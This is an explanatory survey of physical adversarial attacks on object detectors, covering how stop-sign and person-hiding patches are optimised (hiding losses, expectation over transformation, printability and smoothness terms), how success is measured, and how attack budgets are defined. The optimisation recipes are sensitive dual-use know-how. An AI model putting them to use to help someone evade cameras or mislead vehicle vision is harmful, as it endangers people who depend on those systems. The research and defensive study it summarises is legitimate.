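# Physical adversarial attacks on object detectors: attack budgets and measures of control success

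## What does an object detector output, and what can an attacker change in it?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box marks one thing in the picture and comes with a class label, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and robots run detectors on video, frame by frame. An image classifier, by contrast, gives one label for the whole picture and no position.

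An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes its output wrong. Early attacks fooled classifiers by adding noise to image files that was too faint for a person to notice (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). A physical attack instead puts the change into the scene, on a poster, a sticker or a T-shirt, without altering the camera or the computer connected to it.

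It was doubtful at first that physical attacks would work on detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on printed signs that another group had designed against a classifier. Neither detector was fooled. The classifier had received a cropped image of the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. Within a year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) reported in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* a stop-sign poster that YOLO v2 missed in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors.

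### One image, from pixels to boxes

YOLO v2 is old, but its steps are easy to follow and most are still used in current models. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, which gives 1,805 candidate boxes regardless of what the image shows. Each candidate consists of 85 numbers: four for the position and size of the box, one for the probability that the box contains any object (the box confidence, or objectness), and 80 for the probabilities of the 80 classes.

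The detector discards nearly all of these candidates in two steps. First, it multiplies each candidate's box confidence by its highest class probability and discards the candidate if the product is below the confidence threshold. A candidate with a box confidence of 0.8 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9 scores 0.72, which passes the default YOLO v2 threshold of 0.25 given by Eykholt and colleagues. They used 0.1 in their own experiments. Second, because several candidates usually land on the same object, the detector applies non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the candidate with the highest score, drops the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with whatever is left. The boxes it keeps form the final list, and in a typical system later software uses only that list.

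Both steps matter to an attacker. At a threshold of 0.25, a pattern that cuts a score from 0.72 to 0.30 achieves nothing, while one that cuts a score from 0.30 to 0.24 removes the object from the output. If a pattern suppresses only the box that NMS would have kept, a box that NMS would have dropped takes its place. This is why Eykholt and colleagues had to lower the highest stop-sign score among all 1,805 candidates.

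### Other ways of producing boxes

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which predicts positions and classes together in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that probably contain something, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, found two one-stage models, YOLOv3 and SSD, easier to attack than a pair of two-stage models. But RetinaNet, also one-stage, was as hard to attack as the two-stage pair, so the number of stages can't be the whole explanation.

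Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR in 2020, predict a fixed-size set of boxes. Their training matches each real object to exactly one prediction, so duplicates are rare and NMS is unnecessary. Convolutional detectors have since moved away from NMS too. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two output paths. The default path returns at most 300 detections without NMS. The other returns 8,400 candidates, needs NMS, and is usually slightly more accurate. Neither path has the separate objectness score of YOLO v2; the model detects an object if some class scores high enough. To hide an object from this kind of model or create a false one, an attacker must therefore change the class scores.

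All of these detectors normally have a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes the list as text when it runs. In the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, the model turns each image location into a vector z and each prompted word into a vector w, and computes

score = sigmoid(e^τ · (z · w) + b),

where τ and b are numbers learned in training and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. From there on the pipeline is the familiar one. The difference for an attacker is that the operator can change the class list after the pattern has gone to the printer.

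Vision-language models, the chatbot-style models that accept images as well as text, write their boxes as text. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Rex-Omni, which writes each coordinate as one of 1,000 tokens, for the values 0 to 999, so a box takes four tokens. If the requested object is absent, the model writes "None". An attacker would have to change which tokens the model generates, because there is no list of scored candidates and so no score to push below a threshold.

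### When is a box correct?

Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. If two boxes have the same height and are both 90 pixels wide, and one is shifted sideways from the other by 30 pixels, they share a strip 60 pixels wide and together cover a strip 120 pixels wide, so their IoU is 0.5. This is the usual threshold for counting a detector's box as correct.

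Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose an image shows three people and the detector returns four "person" boxes, one of them on a coat stand:

| Box | Score | IoU with a real person | Correct at 0.5? | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
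| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | yes | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| C (coat stand) | 0.60 | 0 | no | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/3 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector reports A, B and C, for a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds D and raises both figures. Average precision avoids choosing a threshold by averaging the precision at each point where the detector finds a new person, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this number over all classes. COCO, the standard benchmark with 80 everyday classes, also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that papers use these terms differently. An mAP figure therefore needs its definition beside it.

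If a patch lowers the score of box D from 0.30 to 0.20, a system with a threshold of 0.25 no longer reports the third person. Average precision is still 0.92, because the order of the boxes hasn't changed. A running system can therefore lose a detection without a drop in mAP, and vice versa.

The working threshold also varies a good deal between models, so an attacker who doesn't know it can't tell how far a score has to fall. Jiang and colleagues tuned each conventional detector's threshold for the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on COCO, and got 0.24 for DyHead and 0.78 for DETR.

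Vision-language models don't give reliable confidence scores, which average precision needs to rank detections. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) sets every confidence to 1.0, while Jiang and colleagues compared F1 instead of average precision. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Rex-Omni reached 72.0 against 68.8 for DINO-R50, a conventional transformer detector, but at 0.95 it reached 15.9 against 21.1. The larger model in *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), a newer system of the same kind, scores 74.0 and 19.5 at the same thresholds. These models now find everyday objects about as well as specialized detectors do, but they place the edges of the box less precisely.

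### What the attacker has, and where the pattern goes

An adversarial pattern is an arrangement of colours optimised to change a model's output. It can be faint noise over the whole image, with a limit on how much any pixel may change, or an adversarial patch, which is confined to one region but can use any colours there. Physical attacks tend to use patches and painted textures because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker can't repaint parts of the scene such as the sky.

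In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixels of the image file, which assumes some control over the camera's data. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) defines a physical attack as one in which the attacker modifies a real object, which the camera then captures. Many patches meant for print have been tested only digitally, by pasting the pattern into image files.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each pixel affects each score. A black-box attacker lacks this access, and either queries the model and observes its outputs or builds the pattern on a different model, a surrogate, and hopes that it transfers. The term "grey-box" is best avoided because surveys define it differently. Nguyen and colleagues mean partial knowledge of the target, while Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical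 Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, mean transfer from one model to another. Many studies also mix white-box and black-box settings. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the attacker makes the patch with full knowledge of one person detector and expects it to work on unknown ones, so tests on that detector are white-box and tests on the others are black-box.

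An attacker can tailor a pattern to one image or make a universal one that works on many. Tailored patterns are generally stronger, but universal ones can still be strong enough to defeat a detector, at least when added to image files. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists DPatch, a universal 40 × 40 pixel patch from 2018, as reducing mAP on the VOC 2007 benchmark from 65.7% to zero. Physical attackers can hardly use patterns tailored to one image, because a camera never captures the same image twice. A printed pattern has to work across many views of its scene.

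### Kinds of control

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, split targeted attacks on detectors into three goals, and most later work keeps these goals under varying names. In a hiding attack (also "vanishing" or "disappearance"), a real object is missing from the detector's final list. In an appearing attack ("fabrication", "creation"), the list gains an object that isn't there. In a relabelling attack, the object keeps its box but gets a wrong class. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines relabelling strictly, requiring that the attacker choose the new label and that the set of correct boxes stay the same.

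An attacker can also move or resize a box. Nguyen and colleagues list several attacks on the part of the network that predicts box shape, including some that shrink boxes and some that reduce their overlap with the real object. If a moved box falls below the IoU threshold, standard scoring records both a false detection and a missed object, so the attack can be counted as successfully hiding the object. Other attacks degrade the output without targeting a particular error, or flood the detector with phantom boxes so that NMS takes too long.

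### Why hiding asks less

To hide an object, an attacker only has to ensure that the detector outputs no box near it with the right label and a score above the threshold. Almost any failure achieves this, whether the box confidence collapses, the class probability spreads across other classes, or the box moves elsewhere. To create a chosen label at a chosen place, the attacker needs one particular class out of 80 to score above the threshold in a box of about the right size and position, and on video this has to hold from frame to frame. To relabel an object, the attacker has to lower the score of the true class and raise that of a chosen one while keeping the box in place.

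The best direct comparison of vanishing and mislabelling comes from Li and Shafto. In each COCO image they picked one correctly detected object as the target and altered the pixels of a different object that did not overlap it. They tested five detectors, using 4,000 images for every combination of detector, goal and number of optimisation steps. Vanishing succeeded significantly more often than mislabelling on all five. They had predicted this because the background class contains everything COCO does not label, and so takes up a large part of the space of possible inputs. If so, it should usually take a smaller change to the image to turn "oven" into background than into "microwave". The experiment supports this explanation less strongly than it supports the result itself. If the size of the change needed determined success, labels that already had a higher probability should have been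 easier to reach. That was true for RetinaNet, but the reverse was true for YOLOv3, and the other three detectors showed no effect. Li and Shafto also edited only image files and did not test printed patches.

Hiding is arguably harder than appearing, because it has to suppress every good candidate on the object, while appearing needs only one candidate to rise. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this difference in *Seeing isn't Believing*. YOLO v3 looks for objects at three scales and reports what it finds at any of them, so they aimed their appearing attack at the scale for small objects, which depends on the fewest pixels. When they filmed their 60 cm poster head-on on a cloudy day, YOLO v3 detected it as the chosen object in over 80% of frames at all distances up to 25 metres. Their hiding attack averaged 60% head-on. The comparison isn't fair, since the pattern filled the whole poster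 while the hiding stickers covered only 20 to 25% of a real stop sign. Still, it shows that fewer conditions do not guarantee a higher success rate.

The hiding attack worked better from far away (89% at 20 to 25 metres, against 70% at 10 to 15) and at wide angles, while the appearing attack worked better close up and head-on. Distance and slant blur the pattern's detail. This weakens the appearing attack, whose pattern must look like an object to the detector, but does little harm to the hiding attack, which only has to disrupt a detection. Zhao and colleagues checked that YOLO v3 still recognised an unaltered sign about as well at wide angles, so the hiding attack's success there was not just due to the detector performing worse at those angles.

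A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack's goal. In one of Li and Shafto's example images, a mislabelling attack on Cascade R-CNN leaves the targeted person with no box at all, which would count as success for a hiding attack but not for a mislabelling one. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Li and Shafto treated an object as detected at an IoU of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.3, while one attack in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues counts as successful only if every box in the image disappears, so a patch that hid only its wearer in a crowd would count as a failure.

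## How is a pattern computed that hides, relabels or creates a detection?

Engineers train a detector by showing it labelled images, expressing the errors in its boxes as a single number called the loss, and adjusting the model's parameters until the loss is small. A white-box attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels of the pattern instead. Both use the gradient to choose their adjustments. It gives how fast the loss changes when each parameter or pixel value increases slightly.

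### The optimisation loop

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how to compute a patch that hides people from YOLO v2. The patch begins as random colours. The program pastes it onto every person in a batch of photographs, randomly varying its size, angle and brightness, and runs the detector. It then computes a loss that is high when the detector still finds people, traces this loss back through the network to the patch, and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps with the updated patch on the next batch. Because one patch has to work on all the photographs, the result is a universal pattern. The photographs don't need to be labelled by hand, because the detector supplies the boxes that show where the people are.

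Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, write a single update as

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J)),

where δ is the patch, α is the step size, J is a loss that the attacker wants to raise, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the patch. (To lower a loss, the plus becomes a minus.) The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the same amount. The clip function moves any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. With α = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.95 and a positive gradient would go to 1.05, which no printer can produce, so clipping sets it to 1.

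The gradient is reliable only near the current pattern. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found that large steps stalled the search. At each step, they changed each pixel by the smallest amount an image file can record, and they usually needed hundreds or thousands of steps. The search can also settle on a mediocre pattern, so Lee and Kolter ran theirs from five random starts and kept the best result. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no effective pattern exists. A black-box attacker has no access to the detector's gradient and must estimate it from queries or use a surrogate model's gradient.

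### A loss for hiding

Suppose three overlapping candidates cover the same stop sign, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. The detector discards the third candidate, and NMS drops the second because it overlaps the first.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | box 1 |
| Only candidate 1 lowered | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | box 2 |
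| Candidates 1 and 2 lowered | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | empty |

The pattern therefore has to push every candidate below the threshold, which is why Eykholt and colleagues minimised the highest stop-sign probability in the whole output:

J_hide = max P(s, b, "stop sign"), taken over all grid cells s and boxes b.

This loss starts at 0.9, and its gradient acts only on candidate 1. Once that candidate's score falls below 0.6, candidate 2 has the highest score and the gradient acts on it instead. The loss can't drop below 0.5 until every candidate's score has, so a low value means the sign is missing from the list.

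The average score reflects the detector's output less accurately. In the example it is 0.6, and lowering the harmless third candidate from 0.3 to 0 would cut it to 0.5 without removing a detection. But when Lu and colleagues tried both measures on Faster R-CNN, they got slightly better patterns from the average, possibly because it acts on all the candidates at once.

The attacker also has to choose which score to lower. YOLO v2 multiplies objectness by class probability, so a small value of either is enough to suppress a detection. Thys and colleagues tried lowering each factor alone and then the product. Lowering the class probability tended to make the detector label a person as something else. One patch trained on the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector's "teddy bear" class seemed to outscore "person". This makes sense because YOLO v2's class probabilities add up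 to one, so lowering "person" must raise other classes. Lowering the objectness avoids this relabeling.

### Losses for relabelling and creating

Faster R-CNN covers a single stop sign with many region proposals of different sizes and classifies each of them separately. To relabel the sign, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, averaged the loss over all m proposals. Leaving out the random changes of view, they minimised

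(1/m) · Σ ℓ(F(rᵢ), y′) + c · ‖x′ − x‖².

Here F(rᵢ) is the set of class probabilities for proposal i, y′ is the label the attacker wants, and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from that label. The second term is the squared difference between the altered sign x′ and the original x, and c sets its weight. A common choice for ℓ is the negative logarithm of the wanted label's probability. If the wanted label is "person", a proposal that gives it a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.1 adds 2.30, so proposals with a low probability for that label contribute most to the loss.

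Faster R-CNN uses non-maximum suppression (NMS) to thin out the proposals before it classifies them. NMS either keeps a box or drops it, so the selection is not differentiable. At each step, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed the gradient through the second stage only. This ignores the pattern's effect on the proposals, but they found it good enough in practice.

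A smaller c allows a more conspicuous sign. For the "person" target, Chen and colleagues made a strong version with c = 0.005 and a fainter one with c = 0.01. They photographed each from 15 positions indoors. The strong sign succeeded at 87% of the positions and the fainter one at 13%, though the two signs came from different printers, which may account for some of the gap. Chen and colleagues also left the white lettering untouched, because limiting the total change alone did not keep the sign recognisable to people.

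For an appearing attack, Eykholt and colleagues describe a two-phase loss. The program raises a candidate's box confidence until it passes 0.2, then switches to raising the probability of the stop-sign class. Since 0.2 × 0.5 equals their confidence threshold of 0.1, a class probability just above 0.5 completes the attack. The formula printed in their paper doesn't match this description, because, read literally, it depends on the class probability only while the box confidence is still too low.

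### Expectation over transformation

Early adversarial images typically lost much of their effect after a rotation or a shift, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) as a remedy. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of size or light, and optimises the average loss over them instead of the loss for one view. For a hiding patch the goal is to minimise

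E over t ~ T of J_hide(x with the patch δ transformed by t).

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the program estimates it at each step from newly drawn random transformations. The original method also measures the attacker's change to an image x by the expected distance E[d(t(x′), t(x))] between the altered image x′ and the unaltered image x after both undergo the same transformation t.

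The following made-up scores for a stop sign, seen from three distances, show what the average does and doesn't secure:

| Pattern | Near | Middle | Far | Average | Hidden at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1 view of 3 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3 views of 3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 views of 3 |

An attacker who optimised only for the near view would rank A and C equally. EOT correctly ranks B above A. But it also ranks C above B, even though the detector finds C from far away, because a very low score at one distance can offset a high score at another.

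If the attacker leaves a view out of T, EOT also gives no protection against it. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the distortion of a steep viewing angle, and Faster R-CNN recognised all three of their strong signs as stop signs at 60 degrees. Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they then placed and rotated the sign at random in every round. The usual rotation ranges are fairly modest. Eykholt and colleagues rotated the sign within the image plane, Thys and colleagues turned their patch by up to 20 degrees each way, and Wang and colleagues give 15 degrees as typical.

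### Non-printability score and total variation

Printers can't produce every colour that a screen can. The non-printability score (NPS) adds up, for each pixel p of the patch, the distance to the nearest colour c in a set C of printable ones:

NPS = Σ over p of min over c in C of |p − c|.

If a printer can produce three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, then a patch of three pixels with values 0, 0.5 and 0.7 has distances of 0.1, 0 and 0.2 to the nearest printable grey, so its non-printability score (NPS) is 0.3. Minimising the NPS moves the patch towards colours in the printable set, which helps only if the set matches what the printer can produce. Eykholt and colleagues note that a printer may also render a colour within its range differently from the screen.

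The NPS takes no account of where the pixels are. A patch made of fine black and white speckles can score zero, although a camera a few metres away would see grey. Total variation (TV) deals with this by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σ over i, j of √((p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²).

In a single row of pixels, total variation (TV) is the sum of the sizes of the jumps between neighbours. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a TV of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same colours and a TV of 1. A smooth ramp from 0 to 1 also has a TV of 1, so TV penalizes repeated ups and downs rather than sharp edges. Eykholt and colleagues add the absolute differences instead of taking the root of the summed squares, so a pixel that differs by 0.3 from one neighbour and 0.4 from the other counts as 0.7 rather than 0.5. They had first limited the overall size of the change, but this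 gave pixelated patterns that failed at a distance. Switching to TV made the patterns work from farther away.

Thys and colleagues combined the terms into one loss, α · NPS + β · TV + L_obj, where L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. They set the weights α and β by trial. A uniform patch in a printable grey has an NPS and a TV of zero, so weighting these terms too heavily produces a patch that prints accurately but does little more than cover part of the person. Neither term measures whether the printed patch still fools the detector, and printing and viewing weaken the attack even when both terms are low.

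### The dispute over printed stop signs

In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could fool a detector. In July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective of three methods. The effect almost disappeared at 1.5 metres, where the figures were 28% and 27%. When they drove towards altered signs with a camera on the windscreen, the only misdetection was a "sports ball" that lasted for two frames. They argued that a pattern that works only from one distance is not much of a threat, because a car could take a majority vote over many frames.

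The experiment was a seriously flawed test of what is possible. YOLO missed 72% of the *unaltered* prints at 1.5 metres, which left little room to measure the effect of a hiding attack. The patterns came from single images, without EOT. The loss pushed YOLO's entire output towards zero, including the box positions, so much of the optimisation went into outputs unrelated to stop signs. The authors acknowledged that this was not ideal.

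In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that another group's signs also failed to fool detectors. It argued that the classifier had been an easier target because resizing its tight crop of the sign to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector rarely places its box exactly, so a pattern would also have to work when shifted within the box. The authors saw no evidence that such patterns existed, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

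Lu and colleagues computed a pattern to hide stop signs from the detector Faster R-CNN. They took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs, mapped one pattern onto the sign in every frame, and adjusted it to lower the detector's average stop-sign score. A tiny change was enough to fool Faster R-CNN on a single image, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign drastically. Of the three patterns they printed, only the most extreme worked reliably, and only in some settings. When the brighter print of this sign had trees behind it, Faster R-CNN detected it in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for a smaller ordinary sign. When the altered sign had sky behind it and the camera was close, the detector found it in 22 of 24 frames. Lu and colleagues suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped the attack. Patterns confined to part of the sign worked only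 occasionally, even when added to images digitally.

Eykholt and colleagues overcame that last limit in 2018. Besides the poster, they tested two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign, and YOLO v2 missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. They filmed from 30 feet (about 9 metres) until the sign left the picture. They set the confidence threshold below the default, which made the sign harder to hide. But they gave no matching count for an unaltered sign, so the rates include any frames that YOLO would have missed anyway. The stickers also worked poorly when part of the sign was outside the frame. Their attack to make nonexistent signs appear was at an earlier stage. With several copies of a sticker on a wall and a cupboard, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

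In their drive-by test, Chen and colleagues put a real stop sign next to each altered one as a control and drove towards the pair in a car park at 5 to 15 miles per hour. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It labelled the sign meant to look like a person as "person" in 190 of 405 frames, detected nothing in 214, and detected a stop sign in one. The success rate is therefore 47% for relabelling the sign as a person, but over 99% if the attack is scored as hiding, which counts every frame where the detector did not report a stop sign.

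Printed patterns had been shown to fool detectors by this point, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presents EOT as the answer to earlier claims that they couldn't. The sceptics were right that fooling a detector takes large, visible changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a different objection: an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which takes much less effort and expertise, and cars must cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument against using stop signs as an example, but it applies less to someone who wants to walk past a surveillance camera undetected.

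### From signs to people

Stop signs are flat and nearly identical, whereas people differ in build, clothing and pose, and have no fixed place for a patch. Thys and colleagues dealt with this by training on photographs of many pedestrians, placing the patch at the centre of each person's box. The patch is about 40 cm square when printed, small enough to hold in front of the body. They compared their three losses by pasting the patches into test photographs and counting how many people YOLO v2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4:

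| Patch on each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Trained to lower the class probability | 77.58% |
| Trained to lower the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Trained to lower the objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% follows from using the detector's own boxes as the correct answers, so the noise patch is the more useful comparison. Covering part of the body with meaningless colours lowered the score by 13 percentage points, so the best pattern accounts for roughly 61 of the 74 points lost. The class-probability patch lowered the score only 10 points more than noise did.

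Thys and colleagues provide video of the printed patch and say it works "quite well", but they give no counts. Holding the patch in the right place seemed to matter a good deal. The failures in the digital test also came when the patch was off-centre, as one would expect, since it was always placed in the middle of the box during training.

### Patches that do not touch the object

A detector's prediction for one part of the image depends on pixels well outside it, so a patch can in principle affect objects that it doesn't cover. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) exploited this with a small square in the corner of the image. They replaced the image's true labels with a false one that marked the patch as the only object and gave it a class such as "tv". They then adjusted the patch's pixels to minimise the detector's ordinary training loss on that false label. The detector should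 then report the patch and ignore everything else, so the attack both creates a detection and hides real objects.

On the VOC 2007 benchmark, a 20 × 20 pixel patch labelled "tv" cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 0.98%. The effect depended heavily on the label. A patch labelled "cow" cut the mAP to 0.38%, but patches labelled "bike" and "boat" left it at 24.72% and 33.50% after the same amount of training. The paper reports that the untargeted patch reduced YOLO's mAP to zero, and later work quotes this figure, but the values for the 20 classes in the paper's table average 3.4%, the figure Lee and Kolter cite.

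Lee and Kolter found a more serious problem, which is that DPatch never clips its pixels. The patches can contain values outside the range from 0 to 1, and no real image or print can show those colours. They compared DPatch with their own method on YOLOv3 and the COCO benchmark, with and without clipping:

| Patch | mAP, unclipped (threshold 0.001) | mAP, clipped (threshold 0.001) | mAP, clipped (threshold 0.5) |
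|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| DPatch | 9.21% | 39.6% | 26.8% |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.25% | 13.8% | 7.2% |

The clipped patches also had to work at random positions, angles and sizes, while the unclipped ones stayed in the corner, so clipping doesn't explain the whole difference between the first two columns. Under the same conditions, DPatch lost most of its effect and the newer patch kept much more. Lee and Kolter sum up their result as a fall from 55.4% to single digits, but those two figures come from different thresholds. The fall is from 55.4% to 13.8% at one threshold and from 40.9% to 7.2% at the other.

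Their loss is simpler than DPatch's. It keeps the true labels and makes the detector's training loss as large as possible. They suspect that DPatch struggles because its false labels contain a single box, so the loss is already low once the detector recognises the patch, even if it still finds everything else. With the true labels, each real object that the detector still finds holds the loss down. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

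Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections of objects it did not overlap, including moving ones, but the effect was weaker on objects far from the patch. At the side of the scene, the patch had to be larger, and the most confident detections remained. Like Thys and colleagues, they demonstrated the attack but did not report success rates.

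### What later work changed

Later attacks mostly kept the loop and changed the kind of pattern. Wang and colleagues point out that a flat patch pasted into a photograph is a poor model of a patch on a curved surface, and that patches tend to work only from particular viewpoints. One response is to optimise a texture for the whole surface of a car or a garment, sometimes with a renderer, a program that draws a 3D model from any angle. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes patches printed on T-shirts and sets of patches for the face, arms and legs. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) covers attacks that leave the object unchanged, by putting a sticker on the camera, or alter it only briefly, with patterns of light.

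The choice of loss also depends on the detector. The objectness term that worked best for Thys and colleagues cannot be used against a model without an objectness score, such as YOLO26, so the attack has to target the class scores. This may be less of a handicap than it was in YOLO v2, because when a model scores each class separately, a pattern can lower the score for "person" without raising the score for "teddy bear". For a vision-language model that writes "None" when it finds nothing, a hiding loss would presumably have to make that answer more likely.

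## What counts as an attack budget, and how many modifications are needed?

An attack budget is a limit on what the attacker may use. A success rate means little without one, because an attacker who may repaint the whole picture can hide anything in it. The limit can apply to the changed pixels, the size of the pattern, the number of separate pieces, the number of queries to the target model, or how visible the result is. Access to the model's parameters is also a resource, since an attacker without it has to query the model or rely on an attack transferring from another model.

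### Measuring a change to an image file

For image files, the usual budgets are norms, which reduce the whole change to one number. Write δ for the altered image minus the original, with one entry δᵢ per pixel (three in a colour image) and brightness running from 0 to 1. Then

- L0 = the number of entries that are not zero,
- L1 = Σ |δᵢ|,
- L2 = √(Σ δᵢ²),
- L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|.

One attacker might alter a grey image of 416 × 416 pixels by adding faint noise that changes every pixel by 4/255. Another might paste in a 40 × 40 patch that changes each pixel under it by 0.5.

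| Norm | Faint noise | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 173,056 (100%) | 1,600 (0.92%) |
| L1 | 2,715 | 800 |
| L2 | 6.5 | 20 |
| L∞ | 0.016 | 0.5 |

The patch is the smaller change under L0 and L1 but the larger one under L2 and L∞. Robustness under one norm is also weak evidence of robustness under the others. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a study of image classifiers, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can withstand faint changes spread over the whole image and still be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

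### What still makes sense for a printed object

| Budget | What it limits | For a printed object |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed pixels | turns into the area covered |
| L1, L2 | total size of the change | means little |
| L∞ | largest change to any pixel | means little |
| Patch area | share of the object or image, or square centimetres | applies directly |
| Number of patches | separate stickers or posters | applies directly |
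| Queries | runs of the target model | applies while the attacker computes the pattern |
| Visibility | how odd the result looks | applies, but people are the judges |

L1, L2 and L∞ measure pixel-by-pixel differences between an altered image and its original, but in a physical attack the camera never records that original. A cloud passing over the sun can change every pixel by more than 4/255, and *ColorFD* (2026) notes that pixel-level changes rarely survive physical transformations. L0 roughly corresponds to area, but it doesn't measure whether the changed pixels are adjacent. A thousand scattered dots can have the same L0 as one sticker, but only the sticker is easy to put on a sign.

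Researchers often measure visibility with LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a trained neural network extracts from them. This works for judging whether an altered file looks like the original, but it is a poor guide to whether a passer-by would find a shirt strange. Area is also a poor guide. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed patterns on a whole shirt and pair of trousers. The clothes cover far more of the body than a patch does, but wearing them looks more natural than holding up a large board.

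### Area depends on the denominator

In a 416 × 416 pixel image, square patches with sides of 40, 120 and 160 pixels cover 0.92%, 8.32% and 14.79% of its area. The largest patch has sides four times as long as the smallest, so it covers sixteen times the area.

Suppose a 640 × 640 pixel image shows a person whose bounding box is 100 pixels wide and 300 high. A 50 × 50 pixel patch on that person covers 8.3% of the box and 0.61% of the image. Both figures are correct, but they differ by a factor of almost 14.

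Papers measure patch size relative to different things, so "0.2" in one paper and "20%" in another can describe quite different patches. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, measures the share of the image a patch covers, and calls a patch small below 10% and large above 20%. *AdvScene* (2026) sets its default patch at 20% of the target object. Zhang and colleagues make the side of the baseline patch 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box. For the 100 × 300 box, the diagonal is 316 pixels and the side 63, so the patch covers 13.3% of the box. On a square box, the same rule gives 8%.

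The share of the image that a printed patch covers also changes with distance. A square poster that is 160 pixels wide when the camera is 2 metres away is about 80 pixels wide at 4 metres and 40 at 8 metres, so its share of a 416 × 416 image falls from 14.79% to 3.70% to 0.92%. Its share of the object it hangs on stays about the same. That share, together with the size in centimetres, better describes what the attacker made, while the share of the image describes the detector's input in a single frame.

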